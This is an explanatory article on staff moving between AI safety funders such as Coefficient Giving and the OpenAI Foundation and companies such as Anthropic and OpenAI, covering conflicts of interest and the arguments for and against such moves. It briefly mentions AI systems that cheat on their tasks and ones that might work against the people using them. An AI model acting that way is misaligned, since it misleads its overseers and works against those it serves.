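# Staff moves between AI safety funders and frontier AI companies

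## The funders, the companies and the people who moved between them

Private foundations pay for much of the work on reducing risks from artificial intelligence (AI), including research on making AI systems behave as intended, tests of what those systems can do, and proposals for how governments should regulate them. The companies that build the most capable systems also employ people to work on these problems, and both sides hire from the same fairly small field. Over the past decade, some people who ran or informed this philanthropy have gone to work for the companies. Company staff have also moved into jobs where they choose grants.

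Staff moves between safety funders and AI companies matter because much of the work the funders support is a check on the companies. A safety funder is a foundation, fund or advisory body that pays for work on AI risk or recommends that others pay for it. An AI company, here, is one that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some people think talented staff should work wherever they can do the most good, which will often be inside a company. Others fear capture, in which a body meant to check an industry comes to serve its interests, whether or not anyone intends it. Still others accept the moves and trust rules to govern them.

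A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could bias an official decision, or appear to. A person can have one without letting it affect any decision, so saying that someone has a conflict does not accuse them of wrongdoing. The usual remedy is recusal, which means standing aside from the decision.

### The funders and the companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It acts mostly as an adviser, recommending where donors should give their own money. Most of that money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its many other causes include malaria prevention, vaccine research, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It had given away $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give $2 billion that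 year, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Other safety funders are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It relies on expert panels and on people who pass its money on to others. Manifund, an online platform for grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for small projects, mostly support individuals and young organisations.

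Anthropic and OpenAI are the companies that appear most often in the record of moves. A group of OpenAI employees left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. The group included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president.

OpenAI is hard to classify as either a funder or a company because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation received a stake in the company worth $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and it makes grants, some of them for AI safety. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that in mid-2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also held a vote on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Someone who joins the foundation from elsewhere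 in philanthropy is therefore not joining an AI company in the ordinary sense, but is joining the organization that controls one.

### How a grant gets made

A grantmaker investigates requests for money and recommends or approves grants. At Coefficient Giving, grantmakers also look for projects that ought to exist before anyone requests money, and sometimes recruit the founders. Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, describes the investigation that follows as a practical research project on whether to fund something and how much to give. Senior program associates do much of this work. Associate program officers run the more complex projects and manage parts of a team's strategy, program officers design whole grant programmes, and a few senior program officers run an entire area.

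Investigators recommend a grant, and a separate legal body awards it. That body may be a public charity within the Coefficient group, the group's political arm (the Action Fund), the Good Ventures foundation, or a donor-advised fund. A donor to such a fund gives up the assets irrevocably but still recommends which charities receive them, and when. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* sets out these arrangements. The staff who recommend grants work for a limited liability company with a four-person board: Tuna, who chairs it; Moskovitz; Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive.

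Formally, the donors have the final say, both as owners of the money and as half of the adviser's board. In practice, they depend on the adviser's staff. Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on the staff's research and recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Much of a grantmaker's influence probably comes from this early work, because a donor can reject a recommendation but will seldom hear about a project that an investigator dropped after a first phone call.

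Grantmakers on Coefficient's catastrophic-risk teams are each responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year, according to a hiring notice for the teams. Many direct far more than that in their first year, in some cases over $50 million. According to the same notice, the teams' biggest constraint was people rather than money. An experienced grantmaker who leaves for a company is therefore hard to replace, and someone who arrives from a company may soon direct a good deal of money.

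### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient's catastrophic-risk teams, which cover AI and biological threats such as engineered pandemics, expected to direct about $1 billion in 2026, only part of it for AI safety. The AI governance and policy team alone moved more than $140 million in 2025, nearly five times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the team, had earlier resigned from Anthropic's board. Technical safety research received roughly $50 million in 2024, a pace that Berger (2025) called too slow in hindsight in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

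Most of this money comes from one couple, through Good Ventures. Other donors supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that they supplied more than $200 million of the just over $1 billion total in 2025, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths. These shares cover every cause, including chicken welfare and malaria. Good Ventures' share of the AI funding in 2024 was probably higher than its overall share, since the organisation's first big fund with outside donors, worth $104 million over four years, was for lead poisoning.

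Good Ventures' exact share of all AI safety philanthropy is harder to state. The best running overview, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), warns that its figures are often best guesses and that some money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one grants it. But Good Ventures clearly supplies most of the money at the one funder that is many times larger than its traditional peers.

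That leaves grantees exposed to the preferences of two people. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes and, by default, not to expand into new ones. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, according to *An update from Good Ventures*, but grantees in those areas had few other donors of comparable size. Coefficient Giving has appealed for more donors in AI safety, partly because they could support organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund.

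Much of the new money on its way comes from AI companies. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety. By June it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Staff at the companies have also pledged shares to charity, and those pledges could become very large gifts if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Safety philanthropy may come to depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on fortunes tied to the value of AI companies.

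### Four kinds of tie

People who write about these matters often speak of "links" between funders and companies, a word loose enough to cover four quite different things.

An employee has a salary, a manager and, at an AI company, usually equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the employer. Someone who resigns may keep those shares for years. A board member or trustee has authority over an organisation and a duty towards it, but is often unpaid and may have no contact with individual grants. Directors with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves from a single decision and keep their seats, which an employee cannot easily do when the conflict covers their whole job.

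Resigning doesn't end a conflict of interest that comes from a family tie. Someone married to a company executive has a conflict in every job that involves the company, and can only disclose it or stay out of the decisions it affects. Donations can go in either direction, and they create goodwill, and perhaps expectations, even when nobody changes employer. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and company employees now give to charities that safety funders also support.

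Holden Karnofsky's career includes all four, which is one reason why discussion of this subject returns to him so often.

### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded and was co-executive director of GiveWell, which searches for charities that do the most good per dollar and publishes its recommendations. Tuna and Moskovitz met him while he was there. Moskovitz later wrote that the couple's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, especially in farm animal welfare and AI, which other advisers would probably never have raised. Their acquaintance led to a project called GiveWell Labs. According to GiveWell, the project was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017.

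Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy as chief executive and then, from 2021, as co-chief executive with Berger. The two divided the work by time horizon. Berger led on causes where results would show within a lifetime, while Karnofsky, as he explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, had turned increasingly to causes aimed at the very long-run future. Those causes included AI risk, so he led the largest programme of AI safety grants in philanthropy.

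He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, a seat that came with the 2017 grant. He gave it up citing a potential conflict with Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded after working at OpenAI.

Karnofsky withdrew from the funder in stages. He took a leave of absence, during which Berger ran the organisation. In July 2023 Karnofsky (2023) announced on the board's behalf, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, that Berger would be the only chief executive. Karnofsky stayed on as director of AI strategy. He was also once an unpaid adviser to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*.

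In April 2024 he left the staff and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained why in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking, but because he had overseen grants for years, people were still unsure whether he had a say in them, which he considered a significant problem. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage to the president of a major AI company. Carnegie itself appealed to him because its network lay well outside his usual circles and included many people who knew international affairs.

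According to the same note, he would remain on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. A director of a large funder need not be involved in any particular grant, so keeping the seat did not simply undo the step he was taking. But it was in tension with the rest of the note, because it left him with formal authority over an organisation whose decisions he had just said he wanted to be seen to have no part in.

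In the discussion below the note, one reader suggested that he stood to lose more than almost anyone from a pause in AI development, and asked whether the family would sell its shares. He replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of hers. The decision was hers, he wrote, and the shares carried voting rights that mattered for how the company is governed. He added that selling would barely change his position, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, with or without equity. He said he had a significant conflict that was not going away, and noted that the Carnegie post gave him no authority over grants. His disclosure was unusually full, and no rule required him to make it.

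Nine months later he joined Anthropic. Neither he nor the company announced it. In February 2025, after he updated his LinkedIn profile, *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) that he had started in January as a "member of technical staff". A company spokesperson confirmed the hire and said that he reported to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *Fortune* accurately described the hire as quiet, though companies do not announce most of their hires and the title is common in the industry. This one was newsworthy because he was a founder of the biggest safety funder and the husband of the company's president.

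At Anthropic, Karnofsky works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling the risks of increasingly capable models, and on other plans for highly advanced AI. He had promoted policies of this type in his last year or so at Open Philanthropy, and at Carnegie he wrote about the principles behind such voluntary commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Within about a year he had worked on much the same problem for a funder, a think tank and a company. His defenders can say this suggests he went where he could put his ideas into practice, while his critics can point out that ideas developed with a funder's money and standing ended up with one of the companies they were supposed to bind.

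### When Karnofsky left the funder's board

The argument about independence depends a good deal on whether Karnofsky was a director of Open Philanthropy and an employee of Anthropic at the same time. The public documents narrow the possibilities but do not establish whether he was.

Open Philanthropy's research nonprofit listed him as a director in its tax return for 2024 (ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy*), as did the funder's political arm (ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*). American charities must list everyone who served at any point in the year, so the entries prove only that he was a director for some part of 2024. However, both bodies gave the date he stopped being co-chief executive in their returns for 2023, and neither gave an end date for his directorship in its return for 2024. This is weak evidence that he was still on both boards at the end of 2024, the month before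 he started at Anthropic.

The funder's own governance page lists the board members of the company that employs the grantmakers and of the research nonprofit, and Karnofsky is on neither board. The page is undated, but it uses the funder's old name, so it almost certainly predates the change to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its list of directors is also out of date, since it includes Divesh Makan on the research nonprofit's board, where Rakesh Mehta has since taken his place.

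Karnofsky therefore left the board sometime between April 2024 and about November 2025. Neither he nor the funder seems to have announced his departure. His time on the board may have overlapped with his Anthropic job for most of 2025, for a few weeks, or not at all. If they did overlap, nothing published shows whether he took part in decisions about AI grants during that time.

### The record of other moves

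Karnofsky's case is by far the longest and most senior. The table compares it with six others, and the last column shows whether each person chose AI safety grants, a detail that short accounts often omit.

| Person | Move | Date | Chose AI safety grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Olsson | Google Brain and OpenAI to Open Philanthropy; later Anthropic | January 2019; second move later | Yes, at the funder |
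| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy to Carnegie, then Anthropic | April 2024; January 2025 | Yes, oversaw them, but had stepped back before leaving |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | November 2025 | No, did research |
| Aidan Ewart | Anthropic fellowship to Coefficient Giving | January 2026 | Yes, in the new job |
| Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving to OpenAI Foundation | March 2026 | No, science and health |
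| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI to OpenAI Foundation | March 2026 | Yes, in the new job |
| Anna Makanju | OpenAI to OpenAI Foundation | April 2026 | No, helps nonprofits use AI |

Only Karnofsky and Olsson fit the pattern that worries critics most, in which someone chooses safety grants at a funder and later works for an AI company. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) reports that Olsson had already been a research engineer at Google Brain, a forerunner of today's Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI when she joined Open Philanthropy as a senior program associate for AI risk. Part of her job was to interview doctoral students who had applied for the funder's AI fellowship. She later moved to Anthropic, though this move is less well documented than her arrival at Open Philanthropy.

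Joe Carlsmith's case is the best explained, because he wrote several thousand words about it. He joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in the autumn of 2018, went full-time at the start of 2019 and later led its "worldview investigations" team. The team examined the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes, such as how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He did not approve grants, but he had indirect influence over the funder's spending. If his team had concluded that transformative AI was a century away, the funder would have had much less reason to spend heavily on it.

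Carlsmith started at Anthropic in mid-November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude, the company's AI model, should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that a salary and equity could distort his judgement. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. He also wrote that he thought he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Few people who change jobs in this field put so much in writing.

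Jacob Trefethen is often listed among the people who left Coefficient Giving for the AI industry, but his work there was in science and health. He oversaw more than $500 million in grants, including some for work on a strep A vaccine and sickle-cell screening. In March 2026 he left to lead the OpenAI Foundation's programme on life sciences and curing diseases, a move Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Berger has said that the foundation "hired away" a colleague and that the two organisations compare notes on disease research. The foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, but Trefethen's new job is similar to his old one and in the same field, so his move has little bearing on who gets money for AI safety.

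### From the companies to the funders

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, has moved to the company's foundation, where he heads AI resilience. His programme is to fund independent testing of AI models, new industry standards and basic safety research. He also oversees grants on biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on children.

Nobody at the foundation has hidden any of this, and there are sound reasons to want someone with his technical knowledge in the post. The difficulty comes from how the institution is set up. If a group of outside testers applied for money, and its findings could delay a new OpenAI model, the programme lead assessing the application would be someone who helped found OpenAI. The money would come from a stake in the company, and most of the directors above him also sit on its board. Recusal would not work well, because hardly anyone would be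 left to take over the decision.

Two more people who had worked at OpenAI joined the foundation in the spring of 2026, in jobs that do not centre on safety grants. Anna Makanju, previously the company's vice president for global impact, runs a programme that helps nonprofits adopt AI tools. Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI who had since worked at Oracle and Dropbox, became director of operations.

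Aidan Ewart's move was much smaller. According to Coefficient Giving's *Aidan Ewart*, he was an undergraduate at the University of Bristol and an Anthropic Fellow before becoming a senior program associate on the funder's technical AI safety team in January 2026. A fellowship is a lighter tie than a permanent job, but people in his new post investigate grants. The funder is also looking for more recruits with this sort of background. Its hiring notice lists governance or policy work at a frontier AI company among the experience its AI policy team particularly wants.

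Smaller funders have grantmaking roles that a researcher at an AI company can take on in their spare time. Manifund gives chosen individuals a budget to grant as they see fit, and the Long-Term Future Fund has relied on part-time managers to judge applications. A company researcher in either role has a say over safety grants while drawing a company salary. This is a closer overlap than most of the moves in the table, but there is no job change to notice or record. The budgets are small next to Coefficient's, but one such person may decide alone whether an independent researcher gets a first grant.

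Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's announcement is undated, but he must have been appointed after June 2026, when Zico Kolter was the only director with observer status. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

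As a director, Christiano helps decide what the foundation as a whole does, including how it uses its control over the company, whereas Zaremba, as a programme head, chooses grants. The foundation presents Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He has no vote on the company's board, so he is at least freer than most of his fellow directors from a duty to the company's shareholders.

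### What nobody has counted

Nobody keeps a full count of these moves. The cases above are public because the person was prominent, wrote about the decision, or joined an organisation that publishes staff biographies. If a junior grantmaker joins an AI company without announcing it, the only public record will be, at most, an updated LinkedIn profile. The true number of moves is surely higher than seven, but there is no good way to estimate how much higher.

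There is also no figure for how often these moves happen. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 in 2024 alone, across all its causes. Judging whether its AI grantmakers leave for companies unusually often would require knowing how many there were each year, how many left and where they went. Some will have gone to government, universities or the nonprofits they used to fund. Without those figures, a list of memorable names can make a few moves look like many, or hide a steady outflow of people whom journalists don't write about.

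Employment dates also miss the period that may matter most. Someone about to join a company has usually been talking to it for weeks or months, and could be assessing a grant that affects it during that time. Public announcements give the start date of the new job, but not when the conversations began, whether the person told a manager, or which files the person handed over. Outsiders mostly can't see recusals inside a funder either, so a conflict that goes unmentioned may have been handled carefully or not at all.

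The grants are only partly public. Berger explained in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database generally left out money it had advised other donors to give, partly to avoid taking credit for their gifts. As those donors' share grows, so does the part of the funder's influence that outsiders cannot compare with people's careers.

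## The case for moving: influence, knowledge and direct work

Carlsmith and Karnofsky have both explained at length why they work at Anthropic. Neither was an ordinary grantmaker when he left philanthropy, but they have probably made the fullest public case for such a move, and both also raise many points against it.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith first considered the job itself, and thought that working on Claude's guiding document suited him unusually well. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it was plausible enough to try.

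Carlsmith himself raised an objection to the job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't help much with that. It is easy to write "do not take over the world" but hard to build a system that obeys. He gave this objection some weight, but replied that a system could also do terrible harm while following its instructions, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He added that the document could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also expected to learn a lot. He had been writing about AI safety from a distance, and he wanted to find out what his ideas had missed by working with the people most likely to put them into practice.

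More broadly, he argues that AI companies can do things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. A company can run safety research on the most capable models and publish the results. It can show the public how those models misbehave, set standards that the rest of the industry may follow, and use its own AI systems for safety research at the right time. It can also push for regulation, or for a pause, with an insider's knowledge of the technology.

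Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He weighed this against the harm it does by intensifying the race between companies, bringing powerful AI sooner and helping to build risky systems. He judged Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. The industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing other things, some of which might be valuable too.

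The argument is weakest for useful actions that would be expensive for the company. Carlsmith wrote that he was wary of any account in which Anthropic does the right thing at a significant cost to its business, let alone a crippling one. His case is therefore fairly strong for publishing research, which costs little, but much weaker for halting development in an emergency, which might matter more than everything else on his list.

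But his decision to join doesn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world. He reasoned that working for a harmful organisation usually adds to the harm, but that a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people who do safety work at organisations he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He has the same intuition about safety researchers he knows at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez.

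This makes Carlsmith's position hard to refute by criticising the company, because a critic would have to show that his own work does harm. It also makes the position hard to test, because almost anyone in a safety job can believe that their own work does good. Carlsmith acknowledged that people reasoning this way need to correct for bias, and said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake.

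### No adequate plan

Carlsmith has just joined the industry, but his view of it is bleak. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He does not believe any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at a level of risk a prudent civilisation would accept.

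He had spent much of the previous year trying to write down the most promising plan he could find. In his summary, either people get lucky and the problem doesn't require rapid scientific progress, or they get less advanced AI systems to solve it for them. Those systems might do poor work that humans struggle to check, or might work against the people using them. Researchers also could not learn by trial and error, because there would be no recovering from the failures that matter most.

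He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable defence of building it is that someone else will otherwise. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he thinks, no company would be allowed to try, including Anthropic. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own now, because some competitors intend to carry on whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

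A person can therefore accept much of what Anthropic's critics believe and still take a job there. Carlsmith disputes that refusing the job would do more good, given that the race will continue either way.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky relies even more on the claim that the race will continue. He made his case in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Karnofsky thinks too many AI companies simply want to win, whereas many people believe each company wishes to slow down but fears that the others won't. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

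Wiblin suggested that company leaders might be more worried in private than they admit. Karnofsky doubted this and said he would be embarrassed if it proved true. Such private worry would also damage his argument, because a company that stopped might then persuade others to stop.

Assuming the race goes on, Karnofsky sees several ways for a leading company to reduce the risk, and he is most excited about developing cheap safety measures that rivals will copy. His model is Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, where campaigners it funded asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he guessed that they had kept at least half the pledges. He thinks that in AI, more of the work is finding something worth asking for. Someone inside a company can try an idea, find the many ways it breaks, and fix them until a competitor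 could adopt it without falling behind. His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help.

A measure doesn't necessarily make AI safer just because other companies copy it. Karnofsky's example of a technique that spread across the industry was training models on people's ratings of their answers. He acknowledged that some people see this as a commercial innovation that spread because it made the products more useful.

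A company can also try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. Karnofsky sees the Responsible Scaling Policy this way, and he said that most of the AI regulation then under way or expected borrowed heavily from such policies. The policy also had some effect inside Anthropic, where, according to Karnofsky, the security team got more staff after saying it could not meet the new commitments without them.

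Other commitments worked less well, and he wanted the next version to drop some of the language about Anthropic pausing on its own. In April 2024, in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he had described the framework he was promoting as one in which companies have protections ready in time or pause until they do. He told Wiblin that a unilateral pause was never the central idea, and that the original proposal let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally poor protections, as long as it was open about doing so. The two statements are compatible, but his emphasis had shifted in a direction that suits his employer. An outsider has no good way to tell whether he learned from practice which promises are workable or came to see the matter more as the company does.

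Finally, a company can gather data on what its models can do, how they behave in tests and how people use them. Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, tracks broad patterns of use while protecting customers' privacy. This kind of evidence seems the strongest part of Karnofsky's case, because publishing it can help governments and researchers even if no rival copies the company. The company would have to include findings that embarrass it.

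Wiblin's main objection was that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, however careful Anthropic was. Karnofsky largely agreed that this was a risk if no other company adopted Anthropic's measures. But he thought that if most of the industry adopted them, the safer companies would have enough resources to contain the rest. He put the odds that any one person's work on AI safety, including his own, helps rather than harms at only slightly better than even.

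### Neutrality and direct work

Part of Karnofsky's reasoning applies to hardly anyone else. He said the main thing a nonprofit can offer is neutrality, which he lacked because he is married to Anthropic's president. He would face many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic wherever he worked, so he might as well have the advantages. A grantmaker without such ties would lose their neutrality by moving, so for them the same reasoning is an argument against it.

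His other personal reason will be familiar to more people in philanthropy. He said the staff who funded AI safety at Open Philanthropy had little idea how their work was going, and whether a colleague had done well was mostly a matter of opinion. By 2025, plenty of work had a clear goal, such as making a model cheat less often on its tasks, and people could see whether they had succeeded. Such work is a strong attraction for someone tired of judging other people's plans.

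But much of this direct work is done outside the companies, as Karnofsky stressed. Ajeya Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now assesses the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Two of Carlsmith's former colleagues, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, went to the research organisations Forethought and Redwood Research. A wish for more direct work therefore explains why someone leaves a funder, but joining an AI company requires a further reason, such as access to its models or influence over its decisions.

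### Carlsmith's replies to his critics

Carlsmith considered several general objections to joining an AI company. One is that restraining AI development should be the priority, and that people can do this better from outside because the companies have strong reasons to resist. He replied that restraint mostly gives people more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only restraint is worth working on. He added that companies can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation, but this part of his reply is persuasive only to the extent that companies do these things.

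Anthropic has since given him some support. In June 2026 it proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in developing new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the proposal depended on Anthropic's global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement. The company had filed to go public days earlier, and critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. The proposal shows that an AI company will argue for restraint in public, but not that the company will accept restraint when doing so is against its interests, or that safety-minded recruits brought the proposal about.

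Carlsmith has also kept writing about the subject in his own name, on terms he agreed before he joined. In March 2026 he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a long essay on slowing AI down. The job has not stopped him from making the argument, but writing essays inside a company is different work from trying to constrain it as a campaigner or regulator.

Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. This concentration may encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field exposed if the company goes wrong. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real concern, but replied that his particular job was better at Anthropic than elsewhere and that having like-minded colleagues nearby has benefits. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet". His reasoning may justify one appointment, but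 the concentration will keep growing if every good candidate reasons the same way.

Karnofsky defends some of that concentration. He suggested that of every ten talented, safety-focused people who go to AI companies, eight or nine should choose the most responsible one, and one or two should go where they are needed more. He argued that if most of them went to the worst companies, being responsible would no longer help a company recruit. This is a reasonable way to divide people among companies, but it does not address how many should work for a company at all rather than for funders, governments or independent testers.

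The last objection is that joining Anthropic signals endorsement and leads outsiders to trust the company more than they should. Carlsmith responded by publishing his disagreements. He listed criticisms of the company's past conduct, including its former use of secret non-disparagement agreements, and wrote that he might have pushed harder for regulation. This helps people who read his writing at length, but most will learn only that a well-known writer on AI risk now works at Anthropic. He conceded that some misplaced trust may be inevitable. He also said that part of the signal is accurate, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors.

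### From a company to a funder

The argument from knowledge also supports moves from companies to funders. Someone who has worked on frontier models should be better at judging whether a proposed experiment is feasible, whether a result from a small model is likely to hold for a large one, and whether the companies are already doing the work. A funder without staff who have this experience may pay for research that company engineers would recognise as out of date. Aidan Ewart's move from an Anthropic fellowship to Coefficient Giving's technical safety team fits this argument.

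The advantage is limited because a lot of grantmaking isn't technical. Coefficient Giving wrote when announcing its 2026 hiring round that most of the roles did not require deep technical expertise, and that it mainly wanted good judgement, research skills and the ability to learn a complex subject quickly. The round did not include the technical safety team, where a company background should help most. A Coefficient manager wrote in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for applicants, that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university. Company experience is therefore a good reason to hire someone to assess technical research, but a weaker one for most other grantmaking jobs. Former company staff may also bring their old employer's view of which problems matter, and that influence is harder to spot than a technical mistake.

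### What the move costs the funder

All of these arguments are about whether a move does good, but a move that does good can still harm the funder. Carlsmith hardly discussed that harm. His biggest doubt was whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that. He answered objections about Anthropic, the public and his own judgement, and recognised that accepting equity could affect that judgement. He did not ask whether people would find Open Philanthropy's view of Anthropic less believable once one of its senior researchers worked there.

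Karnofsky was more direct about this drawback near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that people still associated him with Open Philanthropy, and that he had ties to Anthropic through family and work. Taking Open Philanthropy's money could therefore create "a real and perceived conflict of interest", though he thought this was fading because he no longer worked there. He gave the conflict as one reason the field needed more donors.

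The burden Karnofsky described falls on other people. A group that tests Anthropic's models with Open Philanthropy's money may have to explain the connection to anyone who doubts its findings, however much good he does at the company. His marriage had created much of the problem before he changed jobs, whereas an ordinary grantmaker who joins an AI company creates a new tie.

The funder also loses the person's work. When Cotra left, Coefficient Giving lost an experienced grantmaker, as it would have if she had moved to Anthropic, but she did not join an AI company. Either kind of departure matters because, by Coefficient's own account, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

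## The case that the moves weaken philanthropy's independence

Critics of the moves fear that safety philanthropy could stop working as a check on AI companies, even if everyone involved acts in good faith and nobody orders it. They see this as a more lasting loss than the departure of a grantmaker, whom a funder can eventually replace.

People who design checks on the AI industry tend to assume that philanthropy is independent of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to watch for signs that humans are losing control of AI, relies mainly on foundations because their money can be fully independent of the companies being watched. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends funding from outside industry to protect academic researchers and private auditors. Philanthropy can't provide this independence if it depends on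 the companies for its money and much of its thinking.

### From shared ideas to shared money

In March 2026 a contributor to an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, published an essay tracing how this could happen. The author's account begins with ideas. Effective altruists decided years ago that AI safety was one of the most important causes, and some of the people they persuaded went to work for AI companies. Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's careers fit this description. Anthropic's ties to the movement remain close. Nearly 30 of its employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind,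 xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab sent between them. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

Some of the companies then made their staff rich. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

The next step in the argument is partly a forecast that the money will return through advisers and funds that the movement built, and will reach organisations that test or criticise AI companies. A lot of it may go elsewhere. Donors who follow GiveWell's advice will mostly pay for aid such as malaria nets and vaccines, and David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first.

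People other than the critics also expect this. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it recommended that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that relied on those donations could have to cut its budget if Anthropic's share price fell, even if it owned no shares itself.

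The last link is the money's effect on people's judgement of what is worth funding. Effective altruists are good at comparing projects with countable results, such as delivering malaria nets. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research grant prevented, so funders rely on experts, many of whom work at AI companies or know people who do. The author worries that donors can ask whether a project is cost-effective without noticing that their own interests have shaped what they consider effective.

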